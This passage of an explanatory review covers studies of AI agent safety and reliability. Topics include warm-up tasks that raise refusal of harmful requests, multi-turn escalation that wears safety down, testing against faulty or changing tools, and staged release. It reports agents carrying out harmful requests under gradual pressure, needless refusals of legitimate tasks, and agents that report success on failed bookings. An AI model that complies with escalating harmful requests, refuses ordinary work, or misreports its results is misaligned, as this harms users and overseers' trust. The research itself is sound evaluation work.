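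### Replacing parts of the history

To find out which part of the earlier conversation matters, the researchers replaced the users' requests, the agent's responses or both. The next table shows the average change across the seven models from 0 to 20 earlier tasks. The last column shows the change in accuracy on API-Bank, a benchmark of ordinary tool calls, for the histories they tested on it.

| Requests in the history | Responses in the history | Safety on SODA (points) | Accuracy on API-Bank (points) |
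|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Real | +25 | +1 |
| Real | Agreeable text, such as "Sure, I can help" | +34 | −13 |
| Real | Random text | +37 | −11 |
| Real | Empty | +24 | −4 |
| Random text | Real | +16 | not tested |
| Empty | Real | +15 | not tested |
| Random text | Random text | +15 | not tested |
| Empty | Empty | +7 | not tested |

Sun and colleagues conclude that the requests matter most. Real requests alone raise safety by 17 points over a history of empty turns, and real responses alone raise it by 8. Real requests with empty responses do almost as well as real interaction, although the agent can learn very little from them about how the tools behave. Most of the safety gain therefore does not seem to come from learning the environment.

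The averages hide large differences between models. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B gained more safety from random text on both sides (65 and 24 points) than from real tasks (52 and 14). The same random text made Qwen3-4B 6 points less safe and Qwen3-30B 3 points less safe. Ordinary requests are therefore important for some models, while others become safer after almost any earlier text.

The largest safety gains are partly misleading, because some of the extra safety probably comes from agents making fewer tool calls and so having fewer chances to do harm. After a history of agreeable replies without tool calls, an agent tends to answer in words instead of using its tools. With such a history, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on API-Bank fell from 79% to 50%.

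### Tests on other benchmarks

Placing ordinary tasks before the tasks of two existing safety benchmarks also raised safety rates. On AgentHarm, which has 176 explicitly harmful tasks, 20 ordinary tasks with real interaction raised the safety rate by an average of 23 points. The gains ranged from 7 points for Gemma4-4B to 47 for Llama-3.3-70B. On Agent Safety Bench, which has 2,000 tasks with less obvious dangers, the gains averaged 8 points and ranged from 3 to 16.

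Agent Safety Bench also provides a partial check for bias in the judge. Claude Opus 4.6 judged SODA and AgentHarm from the full conversation, so seeing many ordinary tasks first might have made it more lenient. Agent Safety Bench uses a different judge, ShieldAgent, and safety still rose for all seven agents. Leniency is also unlikely to explain a rise from 5.7% to 57.8%.

But Sun and colleagues report no comparison between Claude's verdicts and people's. For *TACT-Bench* (2026), which tests agents in adversarial conversations, two people reviewed 100 trajectories and agreed with the model judge 95% of the time on average. That judge's task was easier, because other checks had already established that no forbidden action had occurred and it decided only whether the agent had explicitly refused. SODA's environments record their state, so a program could similarly have checked whether a bank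 transfer took place.

Real interaction had little effect on accuracy in ordinary tasks. After 20 tasks, average accuracy changed by less than one point on both API-Bank and BFCL's multi-turn tasks. Changes for individual models ranged from −3 to +8 points, but most of these could be due to chance because each benchmark had only about 200 tasks.

### What the hidden states show

Sun and colleagues also examined the models' hidden states, the lists of numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. They took the state at the first word of the response to each harmful request and reduced it to two dimensions. A straight line separated safe from unsafe outcomes with more than 90% accuracy. For Gemma4-4B, always guessing "safe" would have been right about 71% of the time, so the states contain information about what the agent will do.

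At depth 0, most points lay on the unsafe side of the line, and they moved towards the safe side as depth increased. The researchers call this mechanistic evidence for the gap, but it adds little to the behavioural results. The line separates runs by their outcome, so when more runs end safely, more points will normally lie on the safe side. The movement does not show what caused the change. A stronger test would shift the hidden state directly, without changing the conversation, and check whether the agent's behaviour changes.

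### Possible explanations

Sun and colleagues suggest that ordinary tasks gradually activate the model's "agent persona", which makes it more cautious. They think the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of the context) is not enough to activate the persona.

Other work makes this explanation doubtful. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) presented harmful requests from AgentHarm to eight open models in several ways. Describing the model as an agent in the system prompt, without giving it tools, changed refusal rates only slightly, by between −2 and +8 percentage points. Showing the models the tools lowered refusal rates in all eight, even when the instructions asked for a reply in words. Llama-3.1-8B refused 94% of the requests in plain conversation and 10% when it had tools and an instruction to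 act.

This may explain why agents are so unsafe at the start of a session, since SODA's agents have tools from the beginning. It does not explain why ordinary tasks then make them safer, since working as an agent seems, if anything, to weaken refusal. Sun and colleagues could reply that only completed tasks activate the persona, but that claim is hard to test without an independent way to detect the persona.

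The effect may not be specific to agents either. In *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, Dai and Patel (2026) studied chat models without tools. They filled the context with examples of an assistant answering harmful requests, then added examples of it answering ordinary ones. The ordinary examples made Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-31B less likely to comply with a new harmful request, had no clear effect on OLMo-3.1-32B, and made GPT-OSS-20B slightly more likely to comply. An earlier OLMo checkpoint, from before preference training, also became more compliant, so the effect of ordinary context seems to depend on training.

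Context length is another candidate. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) added up to 200,000 tokens of filler to AgentHarm tasks. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to 40%, Grok 4 Fast's fell sharply from about 80%, and GPT-5's stayed high. Length alone therefore has no consistent effect. SODA's histories of random text also had mixed effects, making some models safer and others less safe.

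A general rise in refusals is also unlikely to be the main cause, because the agents continued to do ordinary work after real interaction. But the tasks on API-Bank and BFCL look harmless, so an agent that still completes them might have become more likely to refuse legitimate requests that resemble harmful ones, such as deleting a batch of old emails. Sun and colleagues measured needless refusals after a history of example refusals, where the rate reached 13% to 15% for the Llama models, but not after ordinary tasks.

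A simpler possibility is that a harmful request stands out more after a series of ordinary ones. That would explain why real requests matter, but not why random text helped two models. No single explanation fits all seven models.

### Warm-up tasks as a safety measure

Sun and colleagues recommend a warm-up at the start of each session, before a user can reach the agent, in which it completes five to ten ordinary tasks and keeps them in its context. The warm-up leaves a conversation in the context rather than the written lessons that memory-building practice produces. The experiments do not show whether a playbook in the context would also make an agent safer.

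SODA describes the warm-up as almost free, but this is true only in a simulation. Its ordinary tasks include paying an electricity bill, and an agent that repeated such tasks before every session on a live system would spend real money. The booking company could limit the warm-up to searches, although SODA did not test whether read-only tasks are enough. It could also record a warm-up once in a test copy and insert the recording into each session, but the agent might then mistake old room availability for current data. In either case, the extra text adds to the cost of every turn.

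As an alternative that uses fewer resources, the paper suggests inserting ordinary requests with empty responses. This is riskier than the paper implies. It lowered Qwen3.5-9B's safety rate from 65% to 49% on AgentHarm and from 45% to 40% on Agent Safety Bench.

A safety instruction may be a better first step. In another experiment, the researchers added two sentences to the system prompt, telling the agent to prioritise user safety and politely refuse harmful requests. The table compares this instruction with 20 warm-up tasks.

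| Model | Neither | Instruction only | 20 tasks only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.7% | 14.8% | 57.8% | 87.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 23.6% | 60.6% | 61.9% | 87.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 44.1% | 68.9% | 72.5% | 86.9% |
| Qwen3-30B | 59.1% | 77.5% | 79.1% | 87.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 53.1% | 78.6% | 67.4% | 78.8% |
| Gemma4-4B | 61.8% | 71.8% | 75.0% | 82.6% |
| Gemma4-26B | 82.9% | 89.6% | 91.8% | 94.8% |

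For every model except Llama-3.1-8B, the instruction alone came within four points of 20 warm-up tasks or did better. Sun and colleagues emphasise that the instruction does not close the gap, which is true for six of the seven models. Using both the instruction and the tasks was safest for all seven, although Qwen3.5-9B gained almost nothing from adding the tasks. The researchers did not report how the instruction affected ordinary work.

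Even with both measures, 5% to 21% of the harmful requests led to unsafe outcomes, so a company would still need to limit permissions and require human approval.

### Larger models and hostile conversations

As of early December 2026, no replication of SODA on larger or closed models appears to have been published. Sun and colleagues tested only open models of up to 70 billion parameters, citing the cost of the experiments, the need to read hidden states, and the external filters that many providers place around closed models. Those filters would make the model's own behaviour difficult to measure, but they are part of what a customer deploys.

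One of the researchers' experiments suggests that the gap depends on training. They trained Qwen3-4B on AgentAlign, a dataset that combines refusals of harmful agent requests with ordinary tool use. The trained model was safest at the start of the session, at 91.4%, and fell to 82.4% after five ordinary tasks. It was a poor agent, with its accuracy on BFCL falling from 64% to 17% after training, but the result shows that an empty conversation does not always make a model less safe. Developers of leading models may train them on similar data, so the open models' results are a weak guide to how leading models behave.

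The closest evidence on closed models suggests the opposite. *Boiling the Frog* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models, including GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Haiku 4.5, a series of office tasks that led to a request for an unsafe change to a file. In May 2026, the models made the unsafe change less often when the request came in the first turn than when it came in turns 3 to 10. GPT-5.3 Codex made it in 23% of all cases but in 72% of those that escalated slowly.

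This does not contradict SODA directly, because different requests appeared at different positions, and the later ones often followed pressure such as a deadline or a supervisor's wishes. In SODA, the earlier tasks are independent of the harmful request, while in *Boiling the Frog* they lead up to it. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) found a similar effect in ordinary chat, where the share of safe responses fell from nearly 100% to about 45% over 11 turns with a persistent adversary. A warm-up might protect the booking agent from a user who opens with a harmful request, but these results give no reason to expect it to protect against a user who builds up to one.

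## Testing before release and estimating the early failure rate

Before a company releases an agent, it needs to estimate how often the agent will fail on its first tasks. Reliability engineering, the study of how often and why products fail, has methods for this. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) defines reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a stated time under stated conditions. The conditions matter because users make different requests. In one of Zhao's examples, GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on another. The expected success rate is 87% for a user if nine tenths of their requests resemble the first test and the rest resemble the second, and 59% if the proportions are reversed.

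### Early-life failures and reliability growth

Engineers often draw a product's failure rate over its lifetime as a bathtub curve. The rate starts high because some units have manufacturing defects, falls to a steady level, and rises again as parts wear out. Manufacturers can get through the first phase before sale by running each unit for a while. Practice before deployment serves a similar purpose for an agent. An agent's failure rate can also rise later if its tools change, even though software does not wear out.

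In software, the early failure rate falls as developers find and fix faults. Reliability growth models describe this decline. In a common one, the Goel–Okumoto model, the expected number of failures by time *t* is

*m*(*t*) = *a*(1 − e<sup>−*bt*</sup>)

where *a* is the number of failures expected in the long run and *b* sets how quickly they appear. If *t* counts tasks, *a* is 20 and *b* is 0.005, the model predicts 7.9 failures in the first 100 tasks, 4.8 in the next 100 and 2.9 in the 100 after that.

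Such models rest on strong assumptions. *Evaluation of a Foundational Model and Stochastic Models* (2025) lists those of a related model: failures are independent, testing resembles production, and developers fix every fault immediately without adding new ones. An agent can easily violate the last assumption. If its harness saves nothing between tasks, it can keep making the same mistakes, and the failure rate stays flat. A harness that saves lessons can cause new failures when a lesson is wrong.

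*Beyond pass@1* (2026) applies the same vocabulary within a single task, replacing operating time with task duration. This helps to show whether long tasks fail more often, but not whether an agent's early tasks do.

### Finding faults and estimating a failure rate

The number of faults found in testing is a poor predictor of the failure rate. Zhao recounts a study of nine IBM products in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2.

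Zhao therefore separates debug testing, which concentrates on difficult or suspicious cases, from acceptance testing, which samples from the operational profile, the distribution of tasks and conditions in actual use. One set of tests can serve both purposes if the company reweights the results to match that profile. Suppose cancellations and catering orders are 10% of requests to the booking agent but half of its 100 tests. The agent fails 10 of those 50 tests and 1 of the other 50. Its raw failure rate is 11%, but its expected rate in use is 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 2%, or 3.8%.

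Testing an agent differs from testing conventional software in two ways. First, an agent may give different results for the same input in the same state, whereas a frozen, deterministic program will not. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, one model's score on a single task ranged from 0 to 0.679 between runs, although the software started in the same state each time. Second, tasks in one environment share causes of failure. If the booking agent misreads `duration`, nearly every new booking will be wrong, so 30 successful bookings are much weaker evidence than 30 successes on unrelated tasks.

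### Plotting failures by task order

A cold start should appear as a failure rate that is high on the first tasks and then falls. Researchers can measure it as follows:

1. They draw tasks in the proportions they expect in use.
2. They shuffle the tasks into several different orders, called streams.
3. They run the agent through each stream from an empty memory, letting the harness save whatever it would save in deployment.
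4. For each position *k*, they divide the number of streams in which the *k*th task failed by the total number of streams.

Shuffling the task order, as Choi and colleagues did in their test with 18 streams, keeps an unlucky order from looking like a cold start. The failure rate measured at any single position is still noisy. If the true failure rate is 25%, the standard error at one position is about 10 percentage points with 18 streams. Averaging over the first ten positions reduces it to about 3 points.

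An agent with a fixed memory, such as PREPING's, is a useful control. Suppose a learning agent fails 30% of the first ten tasks and 20% of later ones, while a fixed-memory agent on the same streams fails 24% and 20%. About four of the learning agent's ten extra percentage points of early failure are probably due to harder tasks happening to come first, which leaves six for the cold start.

Researchers should compare prepared and unprepared agents task by task. Suppose that on 60 tasks, only the prepared agent succeeds on 12 and only the unprepared agent succeeds on 4, a net gain of 13 percentage points for preparation. If preparation made no difference, each of those 16 tasks would be equally likely to favor either agent. A split at least this uneven would still occur about 8% of the time, so confirming even a gain of this size takes more than 60 tasks.

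If an agent learns from earlier tasks, measuring its failure rate on the first task requires 30 fresh starts with different first tasks, rather than 30 tasks in a row. If the agent's harness saves nothing between tasks, every task is a fresh start, so a single sequence is enough.

### What 30 tasks without a failure show

If an agent fails a share *p* of tasks and the outcomes are independent, it passes *n* tasks in a row with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The upper limit on *p* at 95% confidence is the value at which this probability is 5%:

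*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>

For 30 tasks, the limit is 9.5%. A clean set of 30 is therefore compatible with an agent that fails almost one task in ten. Tighter limits need many more tasks:

| Independent tasks, all successful | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 119 | 2.5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A single failure among 30 tasks raises the limit from 9.5% to 14.9%.

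The calculation is too optimistic if a company retests until it gets a clean set. An agent with a 9.5% failure rate has a 5% chance of passing one set of 30, but a 23% chance of passing at least one of five sets if the changes between sets don't improve it.

Shared causes weaken the evidence further. If tasks fall into groups of *m* and the outcomes within a group have correlation *ρ*, then *n* tasks carry about as much information as

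*n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With six groups of five booking tasks and a correlation of 0.5, 30 tasks are worth about ten. The limit then rises from 9.5% to about 26%.

### Repeated runs and new tasks

A company could also reach 30 runs by repeating three tasks ten times each. This would show how consistently the agent does those three tasks, but it would show almost nothing about how it does on other tasks.

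*cua-speedrun* (2026) shows that repeating the same tasks can add little precision. GPT-6 Astra attempted 50 computer tasks five times each. It solved 42 tasks in all five runs, two in four runs and six in none, for an average of 87.2%. If all 250 runs were independent, the standard error would be 2.1 points. But the 50 tasks are only a sample of what users might ask for, and after allowing for this, the standard error is about 4.6 points. One run per task would have given about 4.7. Running each task five times therefore added almost no precision about new tasks, while running 250 different tasks once each would have reduced the error to about 2.1 points.

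A weaker model can be almost as consistent in failure. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small model failed 83 of 128 coding tasks in all eight runs and solved 10 in all eight. The other 35 had mixed results.

Repeated runs are more useful for comparing two versions of an agent on fixed tasks. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) estimates that detecting a two-point gain on 500 coding tasks takes about nine runs, and detecting a one-point gain takes about 36.

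### ToolBench-X and unreliable tools

Fault injection causes tool failures on purpose to test how an agent reacts, which tests with working tools do not show. It remains rare in practice, and Huo and colleagues report that few agent frameworks support it. In open-source agent projects, only 7–8% of tests cover security, performance, resilience and similar requirements.

*Beyond Function Calling* (Tian, Shi and colleagues, June 2026) introduced ToolBench-X, a benchmark of 1,106 tasks with unreliable tools. A language model wrote the tasks and the tools, and the researchers then added one of five kinds of fault to each task. The examples here come from the booking system, and the success rates are averages over the 12 models tested.

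| Fault | Example | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Specification drift | `create_booking` now expects `length`, but its description still names `duration` | 42.3% |
| Invocation error | Software between the agent and the tool drops the date from a correct call | 26.0% |
| Execution failure | `search_rooms` receives a valid call and times out | 32.6% |
| Output drift | `get_booking` returns the start time inside a new, unfamiliar field | 58.1% |
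| Cross-source conflict | `get_booking` and `list_bookings` give different times for a meeting | 31.9% |

Every task remained solvable, for instance by retrying, using another tool or checking a second source. A script ran each task's recovery path, and human reviewers also checked the tasks. The success rates for different faults are only roughly comparable, because the researchers assigned each fault to tasks that suited it.

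Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite did best, with 51.3%. GPT-5.4 solved 45.3%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 41.0%, and Kimi-K2.6 came last with 21.2%. Newer models do much better than all of these on other tests, so the scores may be out of date.

To find out why agents failed, Tian and colleagues ran five models on 200 of the tasks. Success rates were 35 to 50 points higher with working tools than with faulty ones. When an agent failed with the faulty tools, the researchers gave it another chance, with either a brief hint about the fault or ten more rounds without a hint. The hint raised success by 25.5 to 35.5 points, while the extra rounds added only 3.5 to 11.5. The agents could usually recover once they knew what was wrong, so diagnosis was the main obstacle. In deployment, however, an agent may not learn that it has failed.

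After a first error, agents most often called the same tool again, doing so in 44% to 76% of cases, depending on the model. This is sensible after a timeout but useless if an argument has a new name. An agent could learn the new name from experience, but it could not learn to predict a random timeout, though it might learn that waiting and retrying usually works.

*ReliabilityBench* (January 2026) found that agents also made the opposite mistake, abandoning tasks after a rate-limit error when a retry could have worked. It advises developers to expect 70–80% success in production from an agent that scores 90% on a benchmark. This estimate is a rule of thumb because it is based on simulated faults, not on a measured difference between benchmarks and deployments.

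### MCPEvol-Bench and servers that change

Test results also lose value when the tools change. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traced the published versions of 515 MCP servers. By the latest versions, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and removed 22.1%. In weekly checks of a set of remote servers, the share that worked fell from 72.7% in the first week to 52.0% in the twelfth.

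The benchmark, published in July 2026, simulates updates because old versions of real servers often no longer run. Claude Opus 4.5 rewrote the code of 123 servers in up to five rounds, adding tools, changing arguments or revising descriptions while preserving the original functions. Twelve models attempted 201 tasks on the original servers and again after three and five rounds of changes. Another model, DeepSeek-Chat, scored how well the twelve fulfilled each task from 1 to 10.

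| Model | Original servers | After five rounds | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.24 | −13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.18 | −14.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.77 | −5.3% |

Adding a tool had the worst average effect (−0.96 points), followed by updating a tool's description (−0.81). Removing a tool had a much smaller effect (−0.13). Adding a tool can therefore disrupt tasks that don't need it, and a company that retests only the changed tool could miss the damage.

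The agents had no memory of the original servers and saw current descriptions for each version, so the decline is not evidence of a failure to adapt, as Liu and colleagues describe it. It shows that the revised servers were harder for an agent new to them, or that the tasks suited the original versions better. An agent with notes from the old version might do even worse, as Xu, Yin and colleagues found for outdated experience.

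A test on real server versions does not settle this. GPT-5.4 scored 7.56 on current versions and 6.63 on historical ones. The researchers say this confirms that real updates cause the same problem, but the agents did worse on the older servers. If the tasks were written for the current versions, the result mainly shows that tasks written for one version can be harder on another.

Adding a memory component to GPT-5.4 raised its score on the most heavily revised servers from 6.24 to 6.71, recovering about half of what it had lost. The paper doesn't report the same test on the original servers, where memory might also have helped.

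### When to repeat tests and revise notes

Zhao argues that every reliability estimate should name the version it covers and the changes that make it invalid. For an agent, four kinds of change matter:

- **Tools.** The server adds or removes a tool, or changes a schema, a description or a tool's behaviour.
- **Agent.** The developer changes the model, the instructions, the memory or the harness.
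- **Use.** New users arrive, or existing users start asking for different things.
- **Measurement.** A new reviewer or model judge scores the results.

A program can detect many tool changes by comparing the server's `tools/list` response each day with a saved copy. This comparison misses changes in a tool's behaviour that leave its description unchanged, so the company could also schedule a few read-only calls with known answers. If `get_booking` returns a `duration` of 60 for a one-hour meeting that used to show 4, the unit has changed. The harness should then withhold every note about `duration` until someone has checked the note, and the company should rerun the tasks that depend on that field.

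Periodic tests are also necessary because some changes leave no record. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, followed an agent that conducts job interviews and found that its reliability changed even between logged updates. They estimate that after about five weeks, the uncertainty in an old evaluation was as large as the effect of the biggest update. This estimate is imprecise and comes from one agent, so it does not justify retesting all agents every five weeks.

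### Staged release

A staged release limits the harm from failures that tests missed. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed the developers of 86 deployed systems between April and November 2025. Teams reported releasing agents to their own employees first, where errors do less harm and experts are nearby. Some agents could only read data, and others had to pass checks in a sandbox before their changes reached the live system. In the survey, 68% of agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened.

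The August 2026 deployment checklist by Huo and colleagues recommends a full test in a staging environment that mirrors production. The test should check which records the agent changed as well as its final answer. After release, the company should monitor trajectories for repeated failures and match users' complaints to the trajectories behind them. The checklist also calls for human oversight and rollback procedures, but it doesn't specify how many tests to run or what failure rate is acceptable.

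For the booking agent, the stages could be:

1. The agent does realistic tasks in a test copy.
2. A few employees use it on the live system with read-only tools.
3. It can also make changes, but a person approves each one.
4. It changes bookings without approval, while cancellations and catering orders still need it.

The company should decide in advance how many tasks each stage requires. In the third stage, it should count every call that the reviewer rejects or corrects as a failure of the agent. Otherwise the agent will look more reliable than it is, and the company will see the real failure rate only when the review ends. Rolling back to an older version of the agent does not undo actions the newer version has already taken, such as cancelling meetings.

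Results from one stage carry over only partly to the next. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI in large companies, recommends starting with frequent, repeatable tasks. This produces evidence quickly, but little of it concerns rare and costly actions. Success on a benchmark can likewise fail to carry over to production. In *Can LLM Agents Be Forward-Deployed Engineers?* (2026), agents built systems that turn questions into database queries. Two of eight runs missed the target on the development benchmark, but four exceeded the limit for failed queries on the production workload.

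### Evidence from real deployments

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to report an agent's failure rate, by task or by week, over the first weeks of a real deployment. The closest studies either start too late or measure something else.

Zhang and Esposito's data cover 2,611 scored interviews from March to August 2026. The estimated rate of critical failures, such as lost data or a dropped session, was 2.8% at the start, peaked at 6.3% in May and fell to 2.5% by August. This does not resemble a bathtub curve, in which the failure rate falls from the start. But the company's records of AI interviews go back to 2024, so the agent was probably not new. Also, 73% of the critical failures were problems synchronising sound and picture, which have little to do with an agent's knowledge of its tools.

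*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents a personal assistant that had run continuously since early March 2026. Between 9 April and 2 June, it had 22 incidents in which something failed while every automatic check reported normal operation. People noticed about 70% of these failures by reading the assistant's output. New forms of silent failure appeared at a roughly constant rate, with no sign of an early peak. However, the records omit the first month and do not include the number of failures per task.

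Wu also reviewed 15 of the incidents and found that the existing audits could not have fully prevented any of them. The checks that Wu's team added after each incident would have blocked 13 of the 15 from recurring. The audits' failure to prevent any of the 15 partly reflects how Wu chose the incidents, since a fault that an audit had caught in time would not have been included. Still, tests based on past failures are clearly better at preventing repeats than at predicting new kinds of failure, and a newly connected agent has no past failures on which to base tests.

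*EvidenT* (2026) followed a company assistant with more than 200 users for five months. Users' ratings of its relevance rose by 19%, but these ratings do not measure how often it failed, and users who gave up early may not have rated it.

Data may be lacking partly because companies seldom have a baseline. In Pan and colleagues' case studies, 15 of the 20 teams had no fixed set of test tasks. To measure a cold start in the field, a company would have to record the order of tasks from the first day, the agent and tool versions, and whether each task succeeded. It would also need to check a random sample of apparent successes, because an agent that books fifteen hours instead of one may still report success.
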